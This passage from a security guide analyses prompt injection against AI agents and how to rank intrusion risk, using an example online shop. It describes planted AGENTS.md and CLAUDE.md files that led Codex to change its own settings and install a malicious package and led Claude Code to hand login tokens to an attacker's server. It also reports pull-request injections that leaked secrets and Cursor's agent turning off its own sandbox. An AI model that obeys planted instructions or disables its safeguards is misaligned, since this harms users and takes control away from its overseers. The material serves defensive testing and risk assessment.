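Only the email is clearly prompt injection. The forged click exploits an ordinary software flaw. The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026) reports that the rogue extension cannot supply its own instructions and can only choose from nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's email, documents or calendar. By default, the user has to approve the task. Manifold scores the flaw 7.7 with approval on and 9.6 with it off. Anthropic had not released a fix by 14 July.

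The researchers say the four share the "lethal trifecta", meaning an agent that has private data, reads untrusted sources and can send information out. These conditions describe data theft. For an intrusion, the third should be a tool that can change or run something. The shop's assistant meets this version because it reads strangers' tickets and can change orders, even if it cannot send information out.

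### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers attacking their own test machines. In October 2026, however, Forever Security reported a case that began when its monitoring software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a malicious package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. The package belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years.

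Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traced the instruction to a file called AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder, which was also the agent's working folder. Developers use files with this name to tell coding agents how to work on a project, but nobody knew how this one had got there.

According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the location matters because a website can save a file to Downloads without a click or permission. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but not for plain text. In Forever's reconstruction, the file arrived just as the user left a test page, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026). The customer could have received the file this way, but the reconstruction doesn't prove it.

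The attacker had written the AGENTS.md file for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It was 13 KB long and looked like a dull set of engineering guidelines. The length helped, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there.

Weizman and Samet opened Codex in the folder and gave it a task. In more than 90% of their attempts, whatever the task, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. The changed settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would also run the attacker's command, in any project.

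Weizman and Samet then wrote their own file for Claude Code, named CLAUDE.md. They found Claude Code much harder to fool and had to choose a different attack. In the file, they asked the agent to save a settings change, which they presented as the address of a company's internal gateway. With that change in place, Claude Code sent its requests, along with the user's login token, to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. The researchers used a captured token to take over the account without running any code on the victim's machine.

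Claude Code saved the settings change in about 50% of tests. When it did, the researchers' server could pose as the model the next time Claude Code started in that folder, and send it commands to run. The file was also meant to make Claude Code start a helper agent that would connect to the server immediately. This let the researchers run code in the same session in about a fifth of tests. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* gives 50% as the success rate of the whole attack, but Help Net Security's more detailed account gives it as the rate for the settings change.

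The conditions for the attack are common among Forever's customers. About half of them run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and about a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, so an agent could visit the page that plants the file. Forever sells software that watches for such attacks, so it has an interest in showing that they are common. According to Clubic, the news site BleepingComputer confirmed that a web page could save a harmless AGENTS.md file this way.

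Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. Both vendors advise users to start agents in the project's own folder and to keep approvals and the sandbox on. Forever also recommends reading any unfamiliar instruction file before an agent does. Anyone who finds a planted file should replace their login token and treat any computer that installed function-color as compromised.

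OpenAI had already considered a similar attack, in which a malicious software library wrote the AGENTS.md file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that OpenAI replied that the attack did not add much to the risk of using a compromised library. That was reasonable, because such a library can already run code, but the same reasoning does not apply to the Downloads case, where the attacker starts with only a web page.

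#### Why the two rates do not rank the products

The two tests measured different things, so these figures don't show that Codex is almost twice as vulnerable as Claude Code. For Codex, success meant running the attacker's package, while for Claude Code it meant saving a changed setting. The file in the Codex test was written by a real attacker, and the one in the Claude Code test by the researchers. The closest comparison is probably code run in the same session, where the rate was more than 90% for Codex and about 20% for Claude Code, but the files were still different.

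The published accounts also omit the number of trials. If there were only 10 trials of each, 10 successes would be consistent with a true rate as low as 69%, and five successes would be consistent with a true rate as high as 81%. A fair comparison would need the same goal, the same permissions and equal effort by attackers who tailored their text to each product. Even then, the result would apply only to the versions tested.

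The same caution applies to other published rates. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports that agents sent out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases. This figure measures data leaks, and because it is the highest rate among several tests, it is a poor guide to the typical rate.

### A test procedure

A team can test its own system in four steps:

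1. List every source of text that someone outside the company can influence.
2. For each source, choose a goal that would give an attacker access to a system.
3. Have testers try to reach the goals and change their approach when it fails.
4. Report how often single attempts succeed and how often whole campaigns do.

The list should include text that nobody thinks of as a message. For the shop, it might begin like this:

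| Outside text | Who can write it | Goal for the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | Anyone who opens the chat page | Change another customer's order |
| Past support tickets | Anyone who has filed one | Run a chosen program in the code worker |
| Results from the carrier's tool server | The carrier, or an attacker who takes over its server | Change a delivery address |
| READMEs and web pages that the coding agent reads | Anyone on the internet | Install a package |
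| Instruction files in the agent's working folder | Anyone who can get a file into it, including a website | Change the settings for later sessions |
| Pull requests (proposed changes to the shop's code) | Anyone with access to the repository | Obtain a credential from the build system |

The last row is based on a real test. Elad Meged of Novee Security put instructions into pull requests on the public repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, where the companies' own agents read them automatically. Anthropic's agent leaked secrets, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). The agent had approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output by default. A tester who checked each decision separately could have passed both.

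The goal of each test should be a change that engineers can see in a system, such as a new address in the order database. A common research test measures only whether injected text can make a model print a certain phrase. Success shows that an attacker can redirect the model, but not that the attacker could use any of its tools. Testers should work on a copy of the system with false records and credentials, and use harmless programs such as Forever's calculator.

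Some attacks take effect later. The July email worked through an agent's memory, and the changed Codex settings affected every later session. Testers should start new conversations after each attack and check whether the old text still has an effect. They should also test with approvals turned off if users can do that, since some will.

Published lists of attacks are useful for checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness, but they cannot show that a system would withstand an attacker who studies it. The testers need to know what defences the shop uses and see why their attempts fail. Testing should involve both people and automated tools, with a fixed limit on time or the number of attempts.

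### Success per attempt and per campaign

An attempt is one try at making the model act for the attacker, and a campaign is all the attempts one attacker makes within a given budget. An attacker usually needs only one success, so a campaign can have a high chance of succeeding even when each attempt has a low one.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one success is:

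1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one succeeds with probability 63%. Other combinations give:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The formula also shows that a short test proves little. Suppose the shop's testers make 100 attempts and all of them fail. This would happen about 5% of the time even if the true success rate were 3% per attempt, so the shop cannot confidently rule out that rate. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate must be no higher than about 0.05% per attempt, and the shop would need roughly 6,000 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident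 that it is.

#### Why attempts are seldom independent

The formula is a rough guide because real attempts affect one another or share a cause. Suppose 1% of the texts an attacker might write always work on a model and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is 1% per attempt whether an attacker repeats one text or varies it, but sending one text 100 times gives a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, while sending 100 different texts gives a 63% chance.

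If a refusal shows an attacker which part of the text triggered it, the next attempt is more likely to work, and the formula underestimates the risk. The defender can reduce the risk by blocking an account after several suspicious messages. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their text, so failed tool calls may give early warning.

An attack that succeeds against one company is also more likely to succeed against others. The Friendly Fire text worked on four models without changes, so an attacker who finds such a text can use it against every company that runs those models.

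The shop should therefore measure the campaign rate directly. Suppose 10 testers make 200 attempts each, and 12 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 0.6%. By the formula, about seven of the 10 testers would succeed at least once if the attempts were independent. If only three did, the successes were probably clustered, perhaps because those testers found a wording that worked repeatedly. The shop should report these numbers with the versions and settings tested, and repeat the test when it changes the model.

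### Defences inside and around the model

Developers try to stop prompt injection by writing firmer instructions, training the model to ignore injected ones, or adding a detector that screens the input or output. Many of these defences blocked nearly every attack when their developers tested them against fixed lists. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one, and these attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

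Two of the 12 mainly address jailbreaks. The results for prompt injection include:

| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats text to keep the model on the user's task | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
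| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task a second time with a different request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A buyer who saw only those figures would have thought the problem was almost solved. The rates in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. In the StruQ test, for example, an attack only had to make the model output a fixed phrase.

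Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition in which more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. In a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. This is good evidence that automated testing alone can make a system look safer than it is.

The attackers in the study had plenty of computing power, and in the detector tests they could see how suspicious the detector rated each text. A stranger writing to the shop would not have these advantages, so the success rates are probably higher than most criminals would achieve. But an attacker can practise on a copy of any publicly available detector. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would benefit greatly from a reliable defence.

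A detector can still be useful against attackers who reuse old attack texts. Suppose 1% of their attempts would succeed without a detector. If it blocks 90% of those, their success rate falls to 0.1%, and their chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 63% to about 10%. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. But they found that combining several did not stop attackers who adapted, partly because many successful texts looked like ordinary office notes. A detector strict enough to block those would also block many real customers.

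A list of forbidden phrases is even weaker, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C advises buyers to be wary of any vendor that claims its product stops prompt injection, and to prefer vendors that explain how their products reduce it.

### Whether the model itself can be fixed

Many security researchers think that no improvement to the model will be enough to eliminate prompt injection. David C argues that it is very possible nobody will ever fully eliminate it, because a model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. The AI Now Institute concludes from Friendly Fire that a model update cannot solve the problem. In ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*, Roey Eliyahu, the head of Salt Security, calls the weakness "a structural property of how these agents work".

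Meged attributes the weakness mostly to the software around the model. He told Help Net Security that in his tests "prompt injection was just the delivery mechanism", and that the flaws lay in how that software determined what to trust. Anthropic fixed each flaw he reported, but he kept finding others nearby. His view is more hopeful in one respect, because developers can write fixed rules for ordinary software and check that it follows them.

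The case for improving the model is that training already helps. Codex refused the short version of the installation request, Claude Code resisted the kind of file that fooled Codex, and Claude Code has caught cruder attacks than Friendly Fire. Better defences may also be possible, even though existing ones have failed. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust when developers generated new attacks throughout training instead of using a fixed set, though only against the kinds of attack used in training. They also argue for harder tests of future defences, which suggests they think some could succeed.

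AI Now's conclusion goes further than its evidence, because one text that works on four models shows that those models share a weakness, not that every future model will have it. David C's argument is stronger because it does not depend on particular models, but it shows only that a model cannot guarantee the separation. A model could still learn to make the separation correctly almost every time.

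Whether "almost every time" is good enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and what one success would give them. An attack success rate of one in 100,000 might be acceptable for an assistant that can only suggest a new delivery date. It would be less acceptable for an agent that can run code with a company-wide cloud role, especially if a successful attack text can be reused against every customer of the same model. No defence in Nasr and colleagues' study came close to that rate against attackers who adapted. For now, the shop should assume that anyone who can write text the assistant reads will sometimes be able to use its tools, and should limit the assistant's permissions to those it would let a stranger use.

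## Ranking intrusions by the harm they can do

An assessor who has checked the shop's software, downloads and prompts will have found more weaknesses than the engineers can fix in a month. Some would lead to an afternoon of lost work, and others could put the shop out of business. The engineers should decide what to fix first based on what an attacker would gain from each intrusion and how likely the intrusion is.

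### Six criteria

The assessor can ask the same six questions about every intrusion:

- Reach: what could the attacker read, change or run?
- Exposure of others: how many other organisations would the attacker gain access to?
- Persistence: how long could the attacker keep that access?
- Reversibility: how much of the damage could the shop undo?
- Ease of entry: does the attack need a login, a rare skill or someone's mistake?
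- Evidence of real use: have attackers done this to anyone, and how recently?

Reach, exposure, persistence and reversibility determine how large the loss would be. Ease of entry and evidence of use help the assessor estimate how likely that loss is.

Reach is easy to underestimate because one small permission may lead to others. *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how researchers created a rogue agent in Google's AI platform with only a single edit permission. One compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project.

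Intruders often keep their access for weeks. *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) summarises the 2025 cases of Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. The median time from intrusion to discovery was 14 days, and 122 days for espionage.

Past exploitation of a flaw becomes a weaker predictor of future attacks as time passes. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) followed about 1,000 exploited flaws over six years and estimated how likely attackers were to use each one again within 30 days. The chance fell by about half after 30 days without an attack, then halved again at 90 days and at around nine months. After about a year, attackers were no more likely to use the flaw than one that had never been exploited. The assessor should therefore check the date of the last attack rather than the age of the flaw. Nearly half of the KEV flaws with recent activity were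 attacked almost every day, and four in five of those had received their CVE numbers before 2024.

### What a severity score leaves out

A CVSS score does not account for what the flawed component can reach. If the shop connects the order tool to its gateway, an intruder in the gateway gains much more, but the published scores of the gateway's flaws stay the same.

Attackers also do a lot of damage without exploiting any flaw. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites Verizon's finding that 83% of privilege escalation incidents did not involve exploiting a vulnerability. Excessive permissions are one thing attackers use instead. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* describes integrations that needed very little access but held keys with broad permissions, such as one that only had to read logs but could also edit or delete storage. The code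 worker's cloud role is the same kind of weakness. It has no CVE number or score, but it accounts for the largest figure in the shop's ranking below.

CVSS lets an organisation adjust scores for its own circumstances, but someone must first find out what each component can reach, and that takes most of the effort. The published score is still useful for ranking flaws in components with similar reach.

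### The main kinds of intrusion compared

Seven kinds of intrusion cover most of what can happen to a generative AI system:

| Intrusion | What the attacker gains | Others exposed | What the victim can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway takeover | Provider keys, prompts and answers | Few, unless several companies share the gateway | Can cancel keys, but not recall copied conversations |
| Theft of cloud credentials | Whatever the role allows, up to deleting every machine | Few directly | Can rebuild if the backups survive |
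| Code execution on a developer's machine | The developer's logins and source code | Everyone who installs the developer's software | Can replace logins, but not recall copied code |
| Takeover of a shared integration | Access to every customer's connected system | All customers at once | Can cancel access, but not recall copied records |
| Theft of model use | A paid account with a provider | Few | Can cancel the key and may get a refund |
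| Theft of model weights | A permanent copy of the model | Anyone whom misuse of the model could harm | Nothing |
| Alteration of a shared model or package | A way into each user's system | Everyone who installs it | Can withdraw it, but each user has to remove it |

The quality of the evidence varies a lot between these rows.

#### Gateways and cloud accounts

The best evidence on gateway takeover is still Microsoft's August account of compromised LiteLLM servers. The intruders stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency, but they could have done more serious harm with a gateway's keys and traffic. An assessor should record both the harm seen so far and the harm possible, because the next intruder may have different goals.

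Harm from stolen cloud credentials has been documented for longer. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 59% of the cloud compromises it investigated in 2025, and attackers got in with stolen credentials in 16%. The worst cases involve destruction. Mandiant reports that ransomware groups now seek out and delete backups in cloud storage before making their demands, and that some have locked companies out of their own emergency accounts. The shop's code worker can read all storage but not delete it, so an attacker could do more harm with an administrator's login, which can do both.

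#### Developers' machines and the packages they publish

In a case Mandiant investigated, attackers compromised an npm package and used it to install QUIETVAULT, a program that steals credentials. QUIETVAULT checked the machine for AI command-line tools and gave any it found a ready-made prompt to search for configuration files. It also looked for GitHub and npm tokens and copied them to a public GitHub repository. Other criminals could take them from there, so the victims had to assume that more than one attacker had their credentials.

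An attacker with a publishing token can alter the developer's packages and reach everyone who installs them. In September 2025, a self-replicating program called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 npm packages and collected developers' credentials, according to Verizon. None of the malicious AI models described earlier is known to have spread on that scale.

#### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat assistant, made by Salesloft, that businesses put on their websites. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Such a connection uses an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act in another without a password. The business approves the connection once, and Salesloft then holds the token.

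In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to enter the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. Verizon names Google, Zscaler and Cisco among the victims. Mandiant describes what appears to be the same campaign, without naming the vendor. The attackers compromised the vendor, took a large number of customers' tokens, and exported data from each customer with the platform's ordinary command-line tools. They then used automated scanners to search the exported data for keys and tokens that could open other systems. A token that can only read customer records may therefore lead to an intrusion elsewhere if an employee has pasted a password into a support case.

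Neither installing every patch nor using multi-factor authentication would have protected the customers, because the attackers already held tokens that the customers had approved. Such tokens often remain valid after the user logs out. Cancelling them stops the access, but each customer then has to search its own records for other credentials the attackers may have found.

Neither account describes any manipulation of Drift's model. The attackers wanted the tokens stored in the AI product. Verizon reports that they did much the same in November through Gainsight, another service connected to Salesforce, and reached 285 more Salesforce instances.

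Verizon and Mandiant disagree about who was responsible. Verizon blames the ShinyHunters group, which it treats as the same group as a cluster called UNC6040. Mandiant attributes its case to a different cluster, UNC6395, and uses UNC6040 for a separate campaign in which attackers phoned employees. Verizon's one-sentence summary may have combined the two campaigns, so its list of victims could include companies that lost data through a phone call.

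Exposure of others matters most to suppliers such as Salesloft. The shop holds no other company's tokens, so it scores low on this criterion. It should still list each outside service that holds a token for its systems, because a similar attack on one of those services could expose the shop.

#### Stolen use and stolen weights

Theft of model use, sometimes called LLMjacking, means running models on someone else's account. The OpenCode breach described earlier is the clearest case. A spending cap on the account limits the loss. With a cap of $2,000 a day, a thief can spend at most $28,000 if the shop catches the theft after 14 days, or $60,000 if it goes unnoticed for 30 days.

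No theft of a leading model's weights from its developer's servers is as well documented as the Drift case. The nearest parallel in Verizon's review of 2025 is the intrusion at F5, which makes network equipment. A state-backed attacker had long-term access to F5's development environment and took source code and details of flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. Like source code, weights are valuable and easy to copy once an attacker is inside.

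The harm depends almost entirely on whose weights they are. The shop's sorting model is worth little to anyone else, so ordinary precautions are enough. A company that develops leading models has to plan for the kind of attacker that got into F5, who may be willing to spend years on a single target. Mandiant reports that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor built for stealth, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days.

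### A ranking for the support assistant

A simple way to combine likelihood and harm is to multiply the chance that an intrusion happens in a year by the loss if it does. The result is the expected yearly loss. All the figures for the shop in this example are invented:

| Intrusion | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text reaches the code worker and uses its cloud role | 30% × 50% = 15% | $1,000,000 | $150,000 |
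| Gateway takeover | 10% | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Stolen provider key | 20% | $60,000 | $12,000 |

In the top row, 30% is the chance that injected text causes an attacker's program to run in the code worker, and 50% is the chance that the program then uses the cloud role. The bottom row covers only keys stolen in other ways, such as from a developer's laptop, so that the shop doesn't count keys stolen from the gateway twice.

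The shop's own tests are the best source for the 30%. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a determined attacker will try this intrusion in a given year, and 60% of the testers' campaigns succeeded. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of a successful intrusion that year. The 50% is a guess, but the shop measured the 60% and can measure it again after each change.

Percentages from incident surveys can't substitute for estimates of how likely an attack is. Verizon reports that ransomware was present in 48% of breaches and warns readers not to take this as a 48% chance of being hit. The figure is a share of detected and reported breaches, so it could stay the same in a year with half as many breaches.

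#### How the order changes

Injected text is first by a wide margin, but a change to one number can put something else at the top:

| Change to one assumption | New expected loss | Now first |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower cloud role lets only 10% of injected programs do harm | Injected text: $30,000 | Gateway takeover |
| The gateway is open to the internet, so its chance rises to 40% | Gateway takeover: $160,000 | Gateway takeover |
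| The provider accounts have no spending limit, so a stolen key costs $900,000 | Stolen provider key: $180,000 | Stolen provider key |

The assessor should also work with ranges. If the chance that injected text reaches the worker is between 10% and 50%, and the chance that the worker then uses the role is between 20% and 80%, the expected loss is between $20,000 and $400,000. If the chance of gateway takeover is between 5% and 20%, the expected loss is between $20,000 and $80,000. Because the ranges overlap, the ranking is uncertain. The injection range is much wider, and a week of further testing would narrow it more than a week of discussion would.

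The same arithmetic helps to compare repairs. Narrowing the cloud role might take an engineer two days and, by these figures, would reduce expected loss by $120,000 a year. Rebuilding the gateway could take months and reduce it by at most $40,000 a year. A team should therefore rank repairs by how much expected loss each one removes per day of work, which may give a different order from the ranking of intrusions.

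#### Losses too large to average

Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance each year that an attacker steals an administrator's login and deletes all of the shop's machines and backups, at a loss of $8,000,000. The expected loss is 0.005 × $8,000,000 = $40,000, the same as for gateway takeover. But the shop could survive the $400,000 loss from a gateway takeover, while a loss of $8,000,000 would bankrupt it. The two intrusions rank equally because expected loss doesn't account for whether the company survives.

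Experience is also a poor guide to such small chances. At 0.5% a year, the shop would have a 95% chance of getting through ten years without the disaster, and if the true chance were a tenth of that, it would have a 99.5% chance. Ten years without the disaster would fit either estimate, although the expected loss is $40,000 in one case and $4,000 in the other. The largest losses may also have no precedent. A ransomware attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production for five weeks and did £1.9 billion of damage. Verizon calls it the costliest cyber event in British history, so the records of earlier British incidents would not have included a loss of that size.

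A break-in at a supplier can cause losses at many of its customers at once. For example, if 500 companies each have a separate 1% chance a year of losing $100,000, about five of them suffer a loss in a typical year, for a total of about $500,000. If they all depend on one supplier's store of tokens, and that store has a 1% chance a year of a break-in, the expected total is still $500,000. But in most years no company loses anything, and in a year with a break-in all 500 do, for a total of $50 million.

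The shop should keep a separate list of intrusions it could not survive and deal with each one regardless of its estimated chance. For the stolen administrator's login, it could keep a copy of the backups where that login cannot delete them. Fritz makes a related argument about AI models, that guarantees that rule out an attack are preferable to tests wherever such guarantees are possible. It takes thousands of trials to show that a chance is 0.05% rather than 0.5%, but an engineer can confirm in a few minutes that an account has no permission to delete the backups.

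### What the incident surveys count

Three large surveys from 2026 give some idea of how intrusions happen in general:

| Survey | Sample | Period | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Over 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, including over 22,000 breaches | November 2024 to October 2025 | Incidents that harmed information or systems; a breach is a confirmed disclosure of data |
| Mandiant | Its own investigations of targeted attacks, over 500,000 hours of work | 2025 | How attackers got in, where investigators could tell |
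| IBM | 602 organisations that had a data breach | March 2025 to February 2026 | Costs and causes, as the organisations reported them |

The details of IBM's sample come from TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks*.

Verizon and Mandiant both found that attackers most often got in by exploiting software flaws, which they did in 31% of the breaches Verizon examined and 32% of Mandiant's cases. The figures for other methods depend on how the analysts count. Stolen credentials were the first step in 13% of Verizon's breaches, but attackers used them at some point in 39%.

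Exploited flaws account for only 6% of the cloud intrusions that Mandiant investigated, behind voice phishing (23%), compromised third parties (17%) and stolen credentials (16%). Many generative AI components run in rented cloud accounts, so these figures may be a better guide for the shop than those for all intrusions. Mandiant does not say how many of the cloud cases involved such a component.

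According to IBM, about one in five organisations reported an attack on its AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that only 40% of all the organisations used access controls on their AI models and data, so about 60% had none. The higher share among attacked organisations suggests that the controls help, but it may also mean that organisations with poor AI controls have poor security in general.

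IBM puts the average loss from incidents involving prompt injection at $5.89 million. Only some of about 120 organisations (one in five of 602) had suffered a prompt injection, so a few very expensive cases could have raised this average considerably. The average is therefore an unreliable estimate of the shop's own loss.

A second IBM comparison covers more than attacks on AI systems. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, reports an average cost of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for the others. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives an overall average of $4.99 million. These averages are consistent only if about 46% of the breaches involved AI, far more than the one in five that were attacks on AI systems. The larger group probably includes breaches through AI tools that employees used without permission,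 and perhaps attacks in which criminals used AI.

#### What they cannot count

These surveys don't reveal how often agents obey an attacker's text. Mandiant counts an intrusion as an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE number, and it has no category for prompt injection. It counts a case as stolen credentials when the first sign of trouble is an attacker using a valid login. An agent that changes an order on an attacker's instructions also uses a valid login, so investigators who had only the database's records could easily classify the case as stolen credentials.

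Verizon leaves unknown causes out of its percentages, and much of its report covers breaches only. If an attacker redirected the shop's orders but no data was disclosed, Verizon would count an incident but not a breach. An intrusion that nobody noticed would not appear in any of the three surveys. Verizon also acknowledges that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter its sample and that ransomware may be overrepresented.

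The data are also old for a subject that changes this quickly. Verizon notes in its 19 May announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that its figures predate the latest advances in leading models.

### Familiar failures or obedient agents

Security specialists disagree about whether the worst risk comes from failures that affect all software, such as missing permission checks and stolen passwords, or from agents that follow instructions from outsiders.

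The recorded intrusions mostly support the first view. The AI-related flaws in the KEV catalog are ordinary software flaws, and the Drift attackers stole tokens. Mandiant concludes that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 came from human and systemic failures. Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck describes Check Point's LiteLLM findings as "familiar application security failures", according to Infosecurity Magazine. IBM's results also point to the software around the model. In about one in five of the affected companies, attackers got in through a compromised API, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service, and Joos reports that whether the model was open-source or proprietary made almost no difference.

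The second view rests on what agents can do. Fritz argues that injected text can do more harm as the AI system that reads it becomes more capable. Before companies had widely connected models to other software, he and his colleagues had hypothesised or demonstrated almost the whole range of known cybersecurity vulnerabilities using injected text. At least one real attacker has since written an AGENTS.md file that made a coding agent install a malicious package. People who hold this view can also point out that a model's tendency to obey text usually has no CVE number, which keeps it out of the KEV catalog.

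The first group has much better evidence about what attackers have done. Its argument is weaker when it treats the lack of recorded injection cases as a sign that they are rare, because the usual records have no category for them. The second group has shown many times that injection attacks work, but has few cases in which a victim outside a laboratory lost anything. On present evidence, a company with an unpatched gateway on the internet should fix that before it addresses the risk of injection through its support tickets.

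The order may change once the shop has secured its gateway. Suppose a patch and a firewall rule reduce the chance of gateway takeover from 10% to 2%, and the expected loss from $40,000 to $8,000. No patch does the same for prompt injection. If a detector reduced the chance that injected text reaches the code worker from 30% to 20%, the expected loss would still be $100,000. Familiar flaws can therefore cause most of the intrusions in a survey while prompt injection is the largest remaining risk in a well-maintained system.

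Many attacks also belong to both groups. In the shop's top row, the attacker gets in because the model follows instructions in a stranger's text, but the loss reaches $1,000,000 because the code worker has a broad cloud role. Excessive permissions are a well-known failure, and the shop can remove them without settling the dispute.

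## Limiting what an attacker gains from one compromised component

Patches, acceptance checks and injection tests make a takeover less likely, but none of them rules it out. Engineers should assume that an attacker will one day control any given component, and check what its permissions would let the attacker do. Those permissions limit the damage, whether the attacker came in through a software flaw, a malicious package or a support ticket.

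OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, distinguishes three properties of an agent. Its reachable surface is everything it can reach, including the outside destinations it can contact. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible once the controls around it have worked. Its maximum completed effect is the worst thing it can finish before someone or something else has to make a decision. If an agent reads customer records and drafts replies, requiring a person to approve each reply reduces the maximum completed effect. But the agent has still read the records and may be able to disclose them another way.

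### Six measures, in order

The first measure removes permissions outright, and each later one deals with what is left. Approval comes last because it uses up people's attention.

#### Removing tools

An attacker cannot use a tool that the component does not have. Engineers need to check each tool's functions as well as the list of tools, because one connection may let an agent search tickets, change them and administer the whole service. The shop's tool server could offer "change the delivery date" instead of general write access to the order table, although the agent would then be unable to complete the occasional request that needs wider access.

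An update can undo this work by adding a function to a tool that used to be read-only, so OpenAI advises holding back new functions until the tool's owner has reviewed them. Tools that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that can only find and move files. Injected text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

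#### Separate, short-lived credentials

If the framework, tool server and code worker share one login, an attacker who takes over any of them gets the access of all three. OpenAI recommends giving each task a token that records who requested the task, which agent is acting and for what purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for a narrower credential that works on one resource for a short time. A separate service keeps the long-lived secrets out of the model's input, so injected text cannot make the model reveal them.

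A thief who copies a 15-minute token has at most 15 minutes to use it, while a stolen permanent key works until someone notices. Issuing short-lived tokens requires running another service, and everything that depends on that service stops if it fails. An intruder who stays on the machine can also keep requesting new tokens. Responders have to both stop the agent and cancel its tokens, because the tokens still work after the agent stops, and work already under way continues after a token is cancelled.

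Separate credentials help little if one component can edit the others, as in the Google case that Fadilpašić reported.

#### The requesting user's permissions

The tool server could limit access to the logged-in customer's own orders instead of relying on its own broad login. It would take the customer's identity from the login session, not from anything the model writes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a customer service chatbot do this either by asking for the customer's credentials when an action begins or by blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session.

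This measure stops an attacker from using their conversation to change another person's order. It also turns away people who cannot log in or who are acting for someone else. It fails when the attacker's text appears in the victim's conversation, because the agent then has the victim's permissions. In EchoLeak, for example, the attacker needed only an employee's ordinary access.

#### Isolated code execution

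A sandbox restricts what a program can do if an attacker gets the agent to run it. For an agent that queries databases and analyses the results in Python, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge that a sandbox does not make the agent less useful, although starting each new sandbox may cause a short delay. An attacker can still explore the sandbox and get data out through the results of the analysis.

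A sandbox does little good if it holds broad credentials, as the shop's code worker does.

The sandbox also fails if the agent can turn it off, as Cursor's agent did when the sandbox blocked a command. In the attack on Claude Code through a planted instruction file, the researchers could use their server to instruct the agent to run commands with its sandbox off, according to Help Net Security. Engineers should enforce the sandbox through the operating system or the cloud account, where the agent has no permission to change it.

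#### Restricted outgoing traffic

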